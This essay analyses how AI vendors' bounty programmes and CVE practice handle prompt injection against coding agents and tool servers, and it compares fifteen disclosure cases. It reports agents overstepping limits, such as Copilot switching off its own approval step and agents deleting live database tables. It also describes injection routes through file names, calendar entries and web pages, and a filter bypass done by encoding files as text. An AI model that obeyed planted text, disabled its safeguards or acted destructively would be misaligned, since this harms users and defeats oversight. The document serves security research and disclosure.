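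Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer assistant, not the programming tool. It excludes injection attacks that have no security impact "on users other than the attacker", so an attack that affects only the attacker's own session earns no bounty. The exclusion does not apply when an attacker's text harms someone else who is using the assistant, as is usual in attacks on agents.

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". An injection qualifies when an outsider's text reliably makes someone's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. OpenAI can therefore pay for a successful attack without deciding whether the agent had a vulnerability.

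Google drew a similar distinction in an older programme for abuse of its products. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google wrote that a vulnerability requires a fix, whereas abuse risks are often "inherent to product features" and call for protection against exploitation at scale. A general execution tool would fit this description of an abuse risk.

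Google has since extended the abuse programme into a dedicated one for AI. According to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems and injections that affect only content. Google's examples of attacks that qualify, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and an injection that makes the assistant summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Neither example mentions a coding mistake, and an assistant might legitimately do either thing if its user asked.

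The May 2026 version of Anthropic's policy does not mention prompt injection by name. Anthropic pays for vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code" and excludes problems with a model's content and responses. An injected prompt that makes Claude run a command is hard to classify under these rules because the model's response is also a tool call. In one such case, Johann Rehberger got Claude's code interpreter to upload a user's private data to his own Anthropic account. Anthropic now treats such attacks as reportable, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

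The three programmes would probably treat the earlier run_command example differently. Suppose a user has turned off approvals and a planted paragraph makes the agent start a stranger's program. GitHub would probably reject the report, because the agent skipped no confirmation that GitHub required. OpenAI's rule doesn't require a skipped confirmation, so the same attack on one of its agents could earn a reward. Google pays for "rogue actions", but it listed this one among Antigravity's known issues, and Google (2023) had already excluded known issues from rewards in its first criteria for AI reports.

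Anthropic's policy covers a similar case. In Claude Code's auto-accept-edits mode, the assistant can modify any file in the working folder, and other software may later execute some of those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible and does not consider this a vulnerability.

### How often the attack has to work

OpenAI requires an injection to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Microsoft asks that a flaw be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version, and Anthropic asks for reproducible steps and a working proof of concept, but neither gives a percentage.

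A success-rate threshold helps staff confirm both the attack and the repair, because a model can respond differently to the same text, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose an attack on a web page succeeds against 10% of the agents that read it, and each attempt is independent. If 20 people's agents read the page, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. This attack would still fall well short of OpenAI's 50% threshold. A maker can also bring an attack below the threshold by training the model to resist it more often, without closing the route the attacker used.

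### Other people's models and tools

An agent often combines one company's model with another's application and a third party's tool server, so people who find flaws also need to know whose programme covers the combination. Microsoft covers third-party and open-source components in Copilot, but directs people who find flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. In December, Microsoft (2025) extended eligibility to any critical vulnerability with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on its online services, regardless of who owns the code. This may not help someone who finds a flaw in a tool server that runs only on a developer's laptop.

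OpenAI's programme covers MCP risks if testers comply with the third party's terms of service. Anthropic may pay $100 when it coordinates a fix that another organisation makes, and pays nothing for flaws in its example MCP servers.

GitHub has a separate rule for its own MCP server, which uses the user's credentials and can reach whatever the user can. To earn a reward, a researcher must show the server returning data or performing an action that those credentials do not permit. This excludes confused deputy attacks almost by definition. If text in a public project causes a model to fetch files from the user's private project, the credentials permit the request and the server has behaved correctly.

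GitHub is stricter about its hosted coding agent, which works in an environment limited to one repository. If a researcher gets that agent to reach a different repository, the report is eligible for a bounty. Either attack could expose the same private files, but GitHub promised to confine only the coding agent, not the MCP server.

| Programme | Does injection alone qualify? | Further effect required | Scope |
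|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | No | Security impact on someone other than the attacker | Copilot and the third-party components in it; OpenAI's model excluded |
| GitHub, Copilot | No | Access beyond what is authorised, exposure of others' data, or a skipped confirmation | Copilot products and GitHub's MCP server; VS Code chat goes to Microsoft |
| Google, AI products | No, if it affects only content | Harm such as a rogue action or stolen data | Google's AI products; jailbreaks excluded |
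| OpenAI, safety programme | No | Harmful action or leak, in at least 50% of attempts | OpenAI's agents, including MCP risks; jailbreaks excluded |
| Anthropic | Not addressed by name | A vulnerability in code or infrastructure | Anthropic's products and systems; model content excluded |

### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft rates reports on a published severity scale it calls a bug bar. Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the scale to problems arising from the use of AI.

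Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its effect and by whether the victim has to do anything. An attack that takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is "critical" if it needs no action from the user and "important" if it does, such as clicking a link. Microsoft lists influencing the model's output separately, below these two. It does not consider extracting the system prompt a vulnerability.

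The scale does not distinguish between a general execution tool and a narrow one. If planted text gets an agent to run a program on a developer's computer, the attacker has acted with someone else's privileges, whichever tool the agent used. On its own, the bug bar would therefore cover many attacks that other makers reject. Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules narrow this by excluding vulnerabilities "based on user configuration or action", including those that require the user to take extensive or unlikely steps.

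The type of weakness also affects the bounty. In Microsoft's Copilot programme, a critical flaw classed as "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection, can earn up to $8,000. A critical command injection can earn $20,000 and a critical code injection $30,000. If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest amount, so a finder whose attack uses both an injected prompt and an ordinary coding mistake has a strong reason to emphasise the coding mistake.

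Google's awards depend more on what an attack does. Particle News reports base awards of up to $20,000 for flaws that allow rogue actions in Google's flagship products and up to $15,000 for flaws that allow theft of sensitive data, with bonuses for quality and novelty.

### CVE-2025-53773: a setting that turned off approval

Microsoft applied these ideas to an agent with a terminal, GitHub Copilot, in the summer of 2025. Copilot's agent mode in the VS Code editor could write files in the user's project without asking, and it saved the changes to disk immediately. One of those files held the project's settings, and one setting could turn off all confirmations, including those for terminal commands. The setting was experimental, but ordinary installations included it.

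In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger describes planting instructions in a source file. When a developer asked Copilot about the file, the agent added the setting, which took effect at once, and then ran Rehberger's command without asking for approval. A web page or the output of an MCP server could have carried the same instructions.

Rehberger reported the attack on June 29. Microsoft reproduced it, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a patch in August. At least two other researchers had found the same problem.

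Both tools worked as intended, one writing a file and the other running a command, but the agent could remove the approval step meant to restrain it. OpenClaw later accepted a similar report about a model that could change its own gateway's settings. Rehberger thought people should approve an agent's file edits in general, because Copilot could also write other files that lead to commands running, such as tasks.json and the list of MCP servers.

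MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) describes a local attack that requires no privileges but needs the user to take part, and that severely damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings give a base score of 7.8. Under the bug bar, the user's participation would make the flaw "important" rather than "critical".

The public record describes the flaw less well than Rehberger did. GCVE classes it as command injection, although the terminal received a complete command of the kind it was built to run. It also lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12, but Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a different editor. A company that used this listing to scan for vulnerable software might miss its copies of VS Code.

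The fix may also have been incomplete. A researcher wrote in a November 2025 social media post, collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had patched the bypass as CVE-2025-64660.

### Copilot reports that Microsoft declined

While Microsoft was preparing that patch, the security company Tenable was trying to report another attack on Copilot in VS Code. GitHub referred Tenable to HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. Tenable eventually found that the extension's security page directed reports to Microsoft, and submitted its report there on August 6.

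Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* explains that Copilot included the names of a project's files in the prompt it sent to the model. Tenable used one file's name as an instruction for any AI assistant to read the file and follow the instructions inside. Those instructions were to run a set-up script, which sent the contents of a file on the computer to an outside website. The user could trigger this by typing "hello", although the attack did not always succeed and some steps needed approval.

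Microsoft replied in October that this was not a security vulnerability, because it matched "the intended design of workspace trust", and planned no fix. Workspace Trust is the VS Code feature that asks users whether they trust a folder's authors before enabling all the editor's features for that folder.

Microsoft rejected Tenable's report but patched Rehberger's. The clearest difference is that Rehberger's attack removed the approval step, while Tenable's left it in place and relied on the user to click. Workspace Trust explains only part of the decision. Rehberger's instructions could have come from a web page, where trusting a folder is no defence, but his demonstration also started with a malicious file in a project that the developer had opened. Tenable pointed out that people may approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that a project could plausibly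 need to run a set-up script. GitHub's current rules would also lead to rejection of Tenable's report, because they treat an approved change as the user's own decision.

In January 2026 the press covered another group of rejected reports, about Microsoft's general Copilot assistant. The engineer John Russell had reported four problems. A summary by the security company TecnetOne lists direct and indirect injections that exposed the system prompt, a way around the limits on file uploads, and the execution of commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. The upload method was to encode a forbidden file as plain text and have Copilot reconstruct it. Microsoft closed the cases with the words "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by HackingPassion.

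Microsoft applied the bug bar and found that the effects stayed within the user's own session and that nobody had gained privileges or unauthorised access to data. The bug bar directly settles the question of the system prompt. Running commands in an isolated environment also does little harm if the person running them is the only one using that environment.

The upload filter is a harder case because Microsoft had set a limit and Russell got past it. OpenClaw's maintainers might have treated that as a bypassed policy. Microsoft's test also requires harm to somebody else, which Russell apparently did not show. He objected that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so the behaviour could not be an unavoidable limitation of language models. Claude's refusals are good evidence that Microsoft could have built a better filter, but not that the bypass harmed anyone else.

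At about the same time, Microsoft patched a flaw that let an attacker target other Copilot users. According to HackingPassion, clicking a link let the attacker's server keep sending instructions to the user's Copilot session, even after the user closed Copilot. The session could leak the user's location, conversation history and recently accessed files. As in Russell's reports, the attacker manipulated what Copilot did, but here the account belonged to someone else.

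### Semantic Kernel and the arguments a model can influence

Microsoft's own researchers have described tool-call arguments in terms much closer to those used by the people whose reports the company declined. In May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. The researchers had reported both flaws to the company's security response centre, and the framework's developers had fixed them.

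The researchers demonstrated CVE-2026-26030 with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted that value into a line of Python code and ran it to filter its list of hotels. A city value containing a quotation mark could therefore add the attacker's code, as in the Chrome extension that Koi Security examined.

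The developers had foreseen the danger, so they accepted only a single expression, searched it for forbidden names and removed Python's built-in functions before running it. The researchers bypassed these checks through Python's type system, using names that weren't on the forbidden list, and launched a program on the computer running the agent. LangChain had the same problem with PALChain, but this time the developers could avoid it because a hotel filter needs very little of Python. In version 1.39.4 of the Python package, they replaced most of the blocklist with a list of permitted operations.

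CVE-2026-25592 involved a plugin that let an agent run Python in an isolated container on Microsoft's cloud. The plugin also had a function that copied files from the container to the computer running the agent. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where to save the file. Injected text could make the agent write a malicious script in the container, then copy it to the Windows folder whose contents run at sign-in. Microsoft removed the marking in version 1.71.0 and added checks on the destination for developers who call the function from their own code.

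Microsoft's researchers drew a general rule from the two cases: "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input." They added that a language model is not a security boundary. Finders make essentially the same argument when a maintainer tells them a tool worked as intended.

Microsoft did not treat the rule as a definition of a vulnerability, which would have covered every command runner that a model can call. The attack on the .NET plugin began with a tool that executes whatever Python the model supplies. The researchers did not count that tool as a flaw, because the container confined the code. They objected to the file-copying function, which let the code out of the container. The rule works better as advice to designers, who should assume that an argument is hostile and limit the damage it can do. It does not settle whether a maker who offers a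 command runner with no such limit has shipped a vulnerability.

Microsoft's researchers headed their closing discussion "Not bugs, but developed by design", meaning that the models had worked correctly and the mistakes lay in the design of the tools around them. The heading is still an odd description of the two flaws, because both have CVE identifiers and one resulted from an accidental marking.

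### Rewards, fixes, advisories and CVEs

Whether a company pays a bounty doesn't reliably show whether it considers the reported problem a vulnerability, although people often assume it does. OpenAI's safety programme pays for problems that may not be vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepts that attackers can get around Claude Code's permission prompt and is working on a broader repair, but warns finders that it will probably close new reports as duplicates. Microsoft likewise may not pay for patterns of vulnerability that it is already "investigating broad mitigations" for. In the last two cases, a finder can correctly report a vulnerability that is eventually fixed and still not be paid.

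A company can also respond to a report by changing its documentation instead of its software. Anthropic may award $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk. Microsoft excluded such reports from an early 2026 bounty event for its workplace Copilot, along with reports of insecure agents that users had built themselves.

Neither a payment nor a fix guarantees an advisory or a CVE identifier. A maker can publish an advisory without an identifier, and another CNA can assign an identifier when the maker has published nothing.

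The researcher Aonan Guan's reports show what can go wrong when a company pays a bounty and does nothing more. Guan attacked three AI tools that work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code projects: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The tools read GitHub content that outsiders can write, and text injected there could make them reveal API keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets.

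According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. Anthropic now offers the same amount, $100, for a report that leads to a documentation change, so it may have regarded the problem as a risk to document rather than a flaw that needed a CVE.

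The silence left people on older versions unaware of the risk. Projects often pin automated tools to one version so that an update cannot unexpectedly break their work, and then need a reason to upgrade. A scanner that looks for CVE identifiers would not have given them one. They also had no reason to check whether an outsider had already taken their keys, which would still work after an update until someone replaced them.

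Microsoft gave Semantic Kernel's users much more guidance. It listed the affected versions and told users to work out how long they had run one. For the hotel-search flaw, it advised them to look for suspicious activity during that period and, if they found any, to replace every credential the agent could reach. It also published search queries to find programs a compromised agent might have started.

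A company that cannot point to a single mistake in its code might reasonably doubt that an attack deserves a CVE identifier, but it should still publish an advisory for people whose secrets were at risk. A flaw can also receive a CVE identifier when users have no update to install. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that Microsoft had assigned CVE-2026-24301 to a chain of three flaws that the security company Varonis found by questioning Copilot about its own restrictions. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers.

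## Who the adversary is, and which test explains the outcomes

Fifteen of the cases described so far are clear enough to compare. In ten, a maker fixed the problem or a CNA assigned an identifier. In the other five, the maker declined to treat the report as a new vulnerability.

| Case | What the tool promised | Who supplied the harmful value | Stated limit crossed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
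| Anthropic's git server, git_diff | Show changes between versions | Author of text the model read | None | Fixed; CVE |
| aws-mcp-server | Run Amazon's command-line program | Author of a code comment | Amazon commands only | Fixed; CVE |
| markdownify-mcp, file tool | Convert a named file to text | Author of a web page | None | Fixed; CVE |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Open a web address | Author of a web page | None | Fixed |
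| Data-science server, run_script | Run a Python script | Unclear from the CVE record | None clearly stated | CVE; no fix listed |
| Vibe-Trading, shell tool | Run commands | Author of a document or web page | None | Fixed; CVE |
| DocsGPT, server settings | Connect to servers over a network | Web user without a login | Network servers only | Hosted service fixed; CVE |
| Antigravity, file search | Find files by name | Author of a source file | Sandbox and command approval | Fixed; bounty paid |
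| OpenClaw, gateway tool | Change the agent's configuration | Author of text the model read | Protected settings | Fixed; CVE |
| GitHub Copilot, settings file | Edit project files | Author of a source file | Command approval | Fixed; CVE |
| Claude Desktop, calendar entry | Full terminal control | Author of the calendar entry | None, if the user had turned off approval | Declined |
| MCP SDKs, launch command | Start the program named in the settings | Anyone able to change the settings | None | Declined |
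| Antigravity, default commands | Run commands, asking when the model sees fit | Author of a source file | None | Known issue; no reward |
| Copilot in VS Code, file name | Run commands the user approves | Author of the project's files | None | Declined |
| Microsoft Copilot, upload filter | Help with text and permitted files | The user | Ban on some file types | Declined |

### The two arguments

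Maintainers who reject these reports argue roughly as follows:

1. The tool did what it offers to do.
2. The operator installed it and let the model use it.
3. The fault lies in a model that followed a stranger's text, or in a deployment that exposed the model to that text.
4. No patch to the tool could prevent this and leave the tool able to do its job.
5. Therefore, the tool has no vulnerability.

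Some experimental evidence supports blaming the model. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios through 18 models and 12 frameworks (the libraries that connect models to tools). The success rate was between 23% and 26% in nine of the frameworks, but across models it ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. However, none of the frameworks had tried to stop the attacks, so the experiment shows that resistance now comes from the model, though it might also be added elsewhere. Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner for tool descriptions, which rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios but flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

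The researchers' side argues:

1. The user gave the agent authority to act for the user.
2. A stranger exercised that authority by writing text that the agent read.
3. The maker knew that models read untrusted text and sometimes obey it.
4. The maker could have shipped a safer default, such as an approval step or a sandbox.
5. Therefore, the product has a vulnerability.

The last step is the weak point, because a product can have a worse default than it needs without being vulnerable. The researchers can support that step with the CVE definition, which covers violations of an "implicit security policy". Almost any product surely has an implicit policy that strangers may not run commands on the user's computer, and no maker in these cases has claimed otherwise.

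The maintainers' best reply is that nobody can enforce such a policy on a command runner attached to a language model. Every such product would then count as vulnerable, including those whose owners want them as they are. Approval prompts help less than they seem to, because people who use an agent to save time will click through them or turn them off.

The researchers' best reply is that a user's permission to run commands covers the user's own requests, not a stranger's. They can also argue that a company has less room to blame the model or the deployment when it supplies most of the parts. Google makes Antigravity, its command tool and one of the models it uses, and Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Desktop. That second argument works well against those two companies but poorly against the developer of a small tool server, who controls neither the model nor the application.

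Even so, a server's author can take some responsibility for injection. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a tool server for Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Its threat model includes injected prompts and false output from the language model, and excludes only weaknesses of the underlying model. Operators can switch off the tools that create, change or delete secrets, a control HashiCorp can offer without promising that any model will resist injected prompts.

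*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) proposed a general rule that servers "MUST treat all tool call parameters as untrusted". It was an individual's draft for the IETF, the internet standards body, and its six-month term ended on December 3. Under the rule, a tool that reads files should open only the folders it needs. But Syed lets operators explicitly allow access to the whole file system, so the operator's choice matters even for this tool. With run_command, the developer has nothing to check in the untrusted argument and can only isolate the command or require approval.

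### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supports part of each argument. He warned that the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix, and he doubted that there would ever be one. His doubt is consistent with the maintainers' claim that no patch to the tool would remove the problem.

David C's article still calls on makers to add safeguards that don't depend on the model and that limit what a deceived model can do. Lists of forbidden phrases can't replace these safeguards, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, that system may be a bad use for a language model.

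The article also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have only the privileges that person would have. Under this rule, Claude would have lost access to the terminal in LayerX's attack when it read the calendar entry, because the entry's author had no right to run commands there. The rule resembles Hardy's remedy for the compiler, but software can apply it just by tracking whose text the model has read, without working out which sentences are instructions.

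This restriction would severely limit programming agents. An agent that had read a stranger's project could no longer run its tests, and running them is often why someone opened the project. A sandbox would ease this by letting the agent run commands where a stranger's privileges would allow little damage.

According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and declined because of better defaults and approaches after a decade of breaches. If prompt injection follows the same course, a catalogue of only individual coding mistakes will omit many of the changes that protect people most.

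### Four candidate adversaries

A maker and a finder can agree on every technical detail and still disagree because they have different attackers in mind.

If the attacker is the user, most of the reports fail, because people who can already run commands gain nothing by having a model run them. PostgreSQL made a similar argument about its administrators. Desktop Commander's maintainer evidently had the user in mind when someone reported a way around its list of forbidden commands, and found it "curious why a user would ask the model to bypass restrictions", according to a reply reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-11490*. But a stranger who plants the request has an obvious reason to want the restrictions bypassed.

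Researchers who report flaws sometimes make it sound as if the user is the attacker. *Takedown* (2025) describes 15 flaws that its researchers reported in coding agents. Vendors dismissed some reports as intended behaviour, which the researchers attributed largely to a threat model in which "the user initiates the attack (e.g., indirect prompt injection)". In an indirect injection, the user only starts the task, and the attacker is whoever wrote the injected text. Two of the reports led to fixes and CVE identifiers. Both concerned agents that misread special characters or line breaks in a command, which is a mistake regardless of who the attacker is.

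When the attacker is a stranger who writes text, the harm is plain, and the maker's answer usually depends on what the maker had committed to preventing. A CVE record can include the injection itself. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists CVE-2026-13341, in which an indirect injection makes Kong's Konnect tool server send unintended requests, and describes it as a confused deputy. The advisories for Anthropic's git server, however, left injection out.

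A malicious tool server is another kind of adversary. Shaikh and Montaruli hid instructions in the tool descriptions and replies that a server sends to the model. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that the framework's documentation treats servers as trusted. LangChain said its library should pass on descriptions unchanged. Deepset, which makes Haystack, classed the behaviour as trusted configuration but agreed to explain the risk better in its documentation.

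Those answers are reasonable for the experiment, where the malicious server ran on the user's own computer. A program already running there can read the user's files without deceiving a model. The answers are weaker for a remote server, which can send the same poisoned descriptions over a network but may have no access to the computer except through the model. Makers accept some reports about malicious remote servers. For example, CVE-2025-6514 covers a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects applications to remote servers. The flaw let a server's login response run commands on the user's machine.

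The model itself can also be the adversary, even when no one has planted any text. OpenClaw takes this view and does not count the model as a trusted party. By that standard, Copilot's ability to switch off its own approval step was a flaw even before anyone wrote an attack. But the model cannot bypass limits in a command runner that has none.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team whose coding agents worked without approvals and could reach live company databases. Two agents deleted tables from those databases during routine debugging. The developers had created the tables as temporary copies and meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything, but no control would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table. There was no obvious vendor to report the problem to, because no attacker or faulty component was involved.

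### Servers that don't know who is calling

Programs other than the user's assistant may be able to call a tool server. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a server cannot tell its callers apart, a problem they call caller identity confusion. For example, some servers log in to Slack once with a powerful account and then use that login for any program that can reach them.

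The study used a purpose-built program to examine 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The program finds where a tool call starts to do something, then follows the code to sensitive operations such as running a command or opening a file, looking along the way for a check that applies to that particular call. If the code alone is inconclusive, the program runs the server and tests whether calls succeed. In an evaluation using 100 projects, its authorisation analysis found 92.3% of true cases for Python and 90.1% for the other two languages, with false-positive rates below 5%.

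Huang and colleagues classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Their breakdown by category lists 2,554 as secure, which apparently leaves 737 without a verdict. About 53% of the 5,400 servers with a verdict were insecure. Popular projects did no better, as only 35% of the classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure.

These figures count patterns in code, so they overstate how many servers an outsider could attack. The attacker in the study is a remote program that reaches a server its rightful user has already authorised. Many servers communicate only with the application that launched them and don't need to tell callers apart. The researchers used a proxy to test these servers and remotely reachable ones the same way.

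The makers reacted quite differently from those in the injection disputes. Huang and colleagues also examined 87 popular projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Developers of two said that similar problems already had CVE identifiers, and a third project had released a fix. The other five were still in disclosure, and one of them was arranging an identifier. The researchers mention no refusals. An unknown program has no right to act with the user's authority, and requiring a login is an ordinary fix.

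A login check would not have stopped LayerX's attack, because the user's own assistant logs in correctly and then passes on the stranger's planted command. One server in the study ran whatever git command it received, and git's settings can start other programs. That server would need both a login check to keep out unknown callers and a limit on the arguments to stop planted commands.

### Four tests

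Four simple tests might explain the 15 outcomes. Each is a yes-or-no question, and a yes predicts that the report will succeed. In the table, "the maker can fix it" means the maker can correct a mistake in code without adding a new restriction or changing a default.

| Test | Outcomes matched, of 15 | Mismatches |
|---|---:|---|
| The action was outside the tool's stated job | 10 | markdownify-mcp, run_script, Vibe-Trading, OpenClaw, Copilot settings file |
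| The attack crossed a stated limit | 9 | git_diff, markdownify-mcp, Chrome extension, run_script, Vibe-Trading, upload filter |
| Someone without authority gained it | 11 | Calendar entry, launch command, Antigravity default commands, Copilot file name |
| The maker can fix it | 11 | markdownify-mcp, run_script, Vibe-Trading, upload filter |

The stated-job test works for narrow tools. It also explains the calendar case, because Desktop Commander offers terminal control and ran commands. The test fails for run_script, which also did its job but received a CVE identifier. It fails again when an agent uses a tool properly to remove a safeguard, as Copilot did by editing its settings file.

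The stated-limit test explains the OpenClaw and Copilot settings cases, but it fails for ordinary coding mistakes. The Chrome extension's author never promised that it wouldn't run code hidden in a web address, and nobody would expect such a promise. Shi and colleagues found that few tools have any stated security limit.

The authority test matches all ten successful reports, but only because it classifies 14 of the 15 cases as vulnerabilities. Guessing "accepted" for every case would also match all ten. The test clearly fails to predict the outcome of the calendar attack. Whoever wrote the calendar entry gained control of a computer, but Anthropic still declined the report.

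For run_script, the result of the authority test depends on whether the attacker calls the tool directly or plants text that influences the script. GCVE includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that attackers could automate the exploit. This fits a server that strangers can call directly better than one they can reach only when someone's assistant reads their text. The table counts the case as a gain in authority on the assumption that the attacker plants text.

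On the strict definition, the maker can fix a problem only if it is a mistake in the code, and identifying a mistake requires knowing what the code was supposed to do or prevent. Asking whether the maker can fix the problem is therefore not a separate test from the rule that accepts any report in which the attack went outside the tool's job or crossed a stated limit, and it has the same four mismatches. On a looser definition, adding a sandbox or requiring approval also counts as a fix. Anthropic could then have fixed the calendar problem and Google the default commands, so the test would predict that nearly every report succeeds.

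A combination of tests fits the outcomes best. A report usually succeeded if the attack went outside the tool's job or past a stated limit, and also gave someone authority they lacked. This rule matches 12 outcomes, including Microsoft's rejection of the upload report, where the user got past a limit but gained no power over anyone else. The three mismatches are markdownify-mcp, run_script and Vibe-Trading, which all received identifiers although the tool did its job and crossed no clear limit.

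In the last two of these, the CNA did not make the product. CNAs with no product to defend seem more willing to list a general execution tool as vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-7593* (2026) is another possible example. VulDB assigned that identifier to the execute_command tool of command-executor-mcp-server, whose maintainer had not replied. The description contains no mention of an attacker bypassing a restriction.

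Fifteen hand-picked cases are too few for small differences in these scores to mean much, and knowing the outcome makes a case easier to classify. Cases outside the table offer a rough check. One is mcp-run-python, which runs Python code in a sandbox. JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001653030* (2026) reports that the code could take control of the tool server, and that the flaw received an identifier even though the maintainers had archived the project and were unlikely to fix it. OSV's *GHSA-6fgp-m6q4-j3q5* covers a second escape, in which the code could reach private services on the host computer.

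Both flaws fit the combined test, because mcp-run-python had promised isolation. They also suggest that a flaw can count as a vulnerability even when no repair is expected. Anthropic had rejected the report about its SQLite server because the code was archived, but the flaws in mcp-run-python were listed in the CVE catalogue even though that project was archived too.

One of Shaikh and Montaruli's rejected reports fits less well. They reported that LangChain's code silently skipped checking whether a tool's arguments matched its schema. A schema looks very much like a stated limit, but LangChain closed the report as "functioning as intended".

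### Predicting the decision and judging it

The combined test is a fair description of what makers do but a poor definition of a vulnerability. Under it, Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, would not count as vulnerable, because its job was to write to whatever file a customer named and no stated limit protected the billing records. The test therefore can't be the right one for later confused deputies.

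The test also lets makers decide how much they are responsible for, as OpenClaw did when it turned off approval prompts by default.

The authority test comes closer to what people want from security, which is to keep strangers from using their computers. But it identifies a harm without showing which product is responsible. In the calendar case, the responsible product could be the calendar connector, Desktop Commander, Claude Desktop or the model.

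The test works better if we also ask whether the product allowed the attack as shipped or only after the operator removed a safeguard. By that standard, the original default in Antigravity and the default in OpenClaw were both vulnerabilities, because a stranger's text could trigger commands before the user had relaxed any safeguard. Claude Desktop is easier to defend if, as Anthropic says, the user had turned off approval. It would be easier still to defend if the "Always allow" button made clear that it also covers commands prompted by other people's text.

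This standard doesn't settle the run_script case. Approval normally happens in the application, and a tool server's author can't tell whether a user has it turned on. An author who relies on approval is optimistic but not obviously negligent. An isolated environment would have settled the case, because the server's author could have provided one without knowing anything about the application.

A maker could also satisfy the standard with an approval prompt so vague or so frequent that nobody reads it, so anyone applying the standard would have to look at what the prompt shows, as Tenable's and OX Security's complaints suggest. And the CVE rules let CNAs excuse a risky default that everyone knows about, and some makers would claim that theirs qualifies.

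### The cost of counting too much or too little

Counting every such attack would produce a very large number of entries. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated scan of MCP tools that generated 27,123 reports, 8,422 of them (31%) about chains of tools. One chain gets around a stated limit, a blacklist of commands, by having the first tool write a script and the second run it. Many other chains would not break any stated limit. If 50 tools read outside text and 20 run commands, they form 1,000 possible pairs, and each pair could carry an attack like LayerX's.

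A CNA could list just the 20 command runners instead. Those entries might never close, because there would be no fixed version to install. Security teams would see the same warnings in every scan and learn to ignore them, along with any new warning that did have a fix.

An entry without a patch can still be useful. The advisory for mcp-run-python recommends that people stop using it immediately and switch to something else. That is good advice for one abandoned package, but it would be useless if applied to every agent with a terminal.

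A CVE identifier does not guarantee that users learn of a flaw either. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes prompt injection flaws that were reported to 67 makers of email agents and agent frameworks. Twenty-two acknowledged the risks, and the reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws had not been fixed when the paper was published. The paper withholds the identifiers so that attackers cannot use them to find vulnerable products. That was probably sensible, but it meant that readers could not use them to check their own software.

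If too few injections are counted as vulnerabilities, users get no warning, as happened with the GitHub Actions tools that Aonan Guan attacked. Companies also lose a reason to improve their defaults, because a company whose product works as described has no vulnerability entry to answer for, however many customers have a bad experience with it.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found seven that excluded attacks resulting from expected model behaviour. Each exclusion may be defensible, but a user harmed by a combination of products could find that every maker involved has one. Shaikh and Montaruli call this an "accountability vacuum". Their five rejections are weak evidence that responsibility is missing everywhere, because they reported only to the makers of frameworks and an SDK, not to the makers of models or finished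 applications. The SDK's maintainers did assign responsibility to the application, which they said should review tool calls. In the calendar case, though, the application's maker passed the responsibility on to the user. In Infosecurity Magazine, LayerX's Roy Paz asked for a "shared responsibility" model that would settle in advance who secures each layer.

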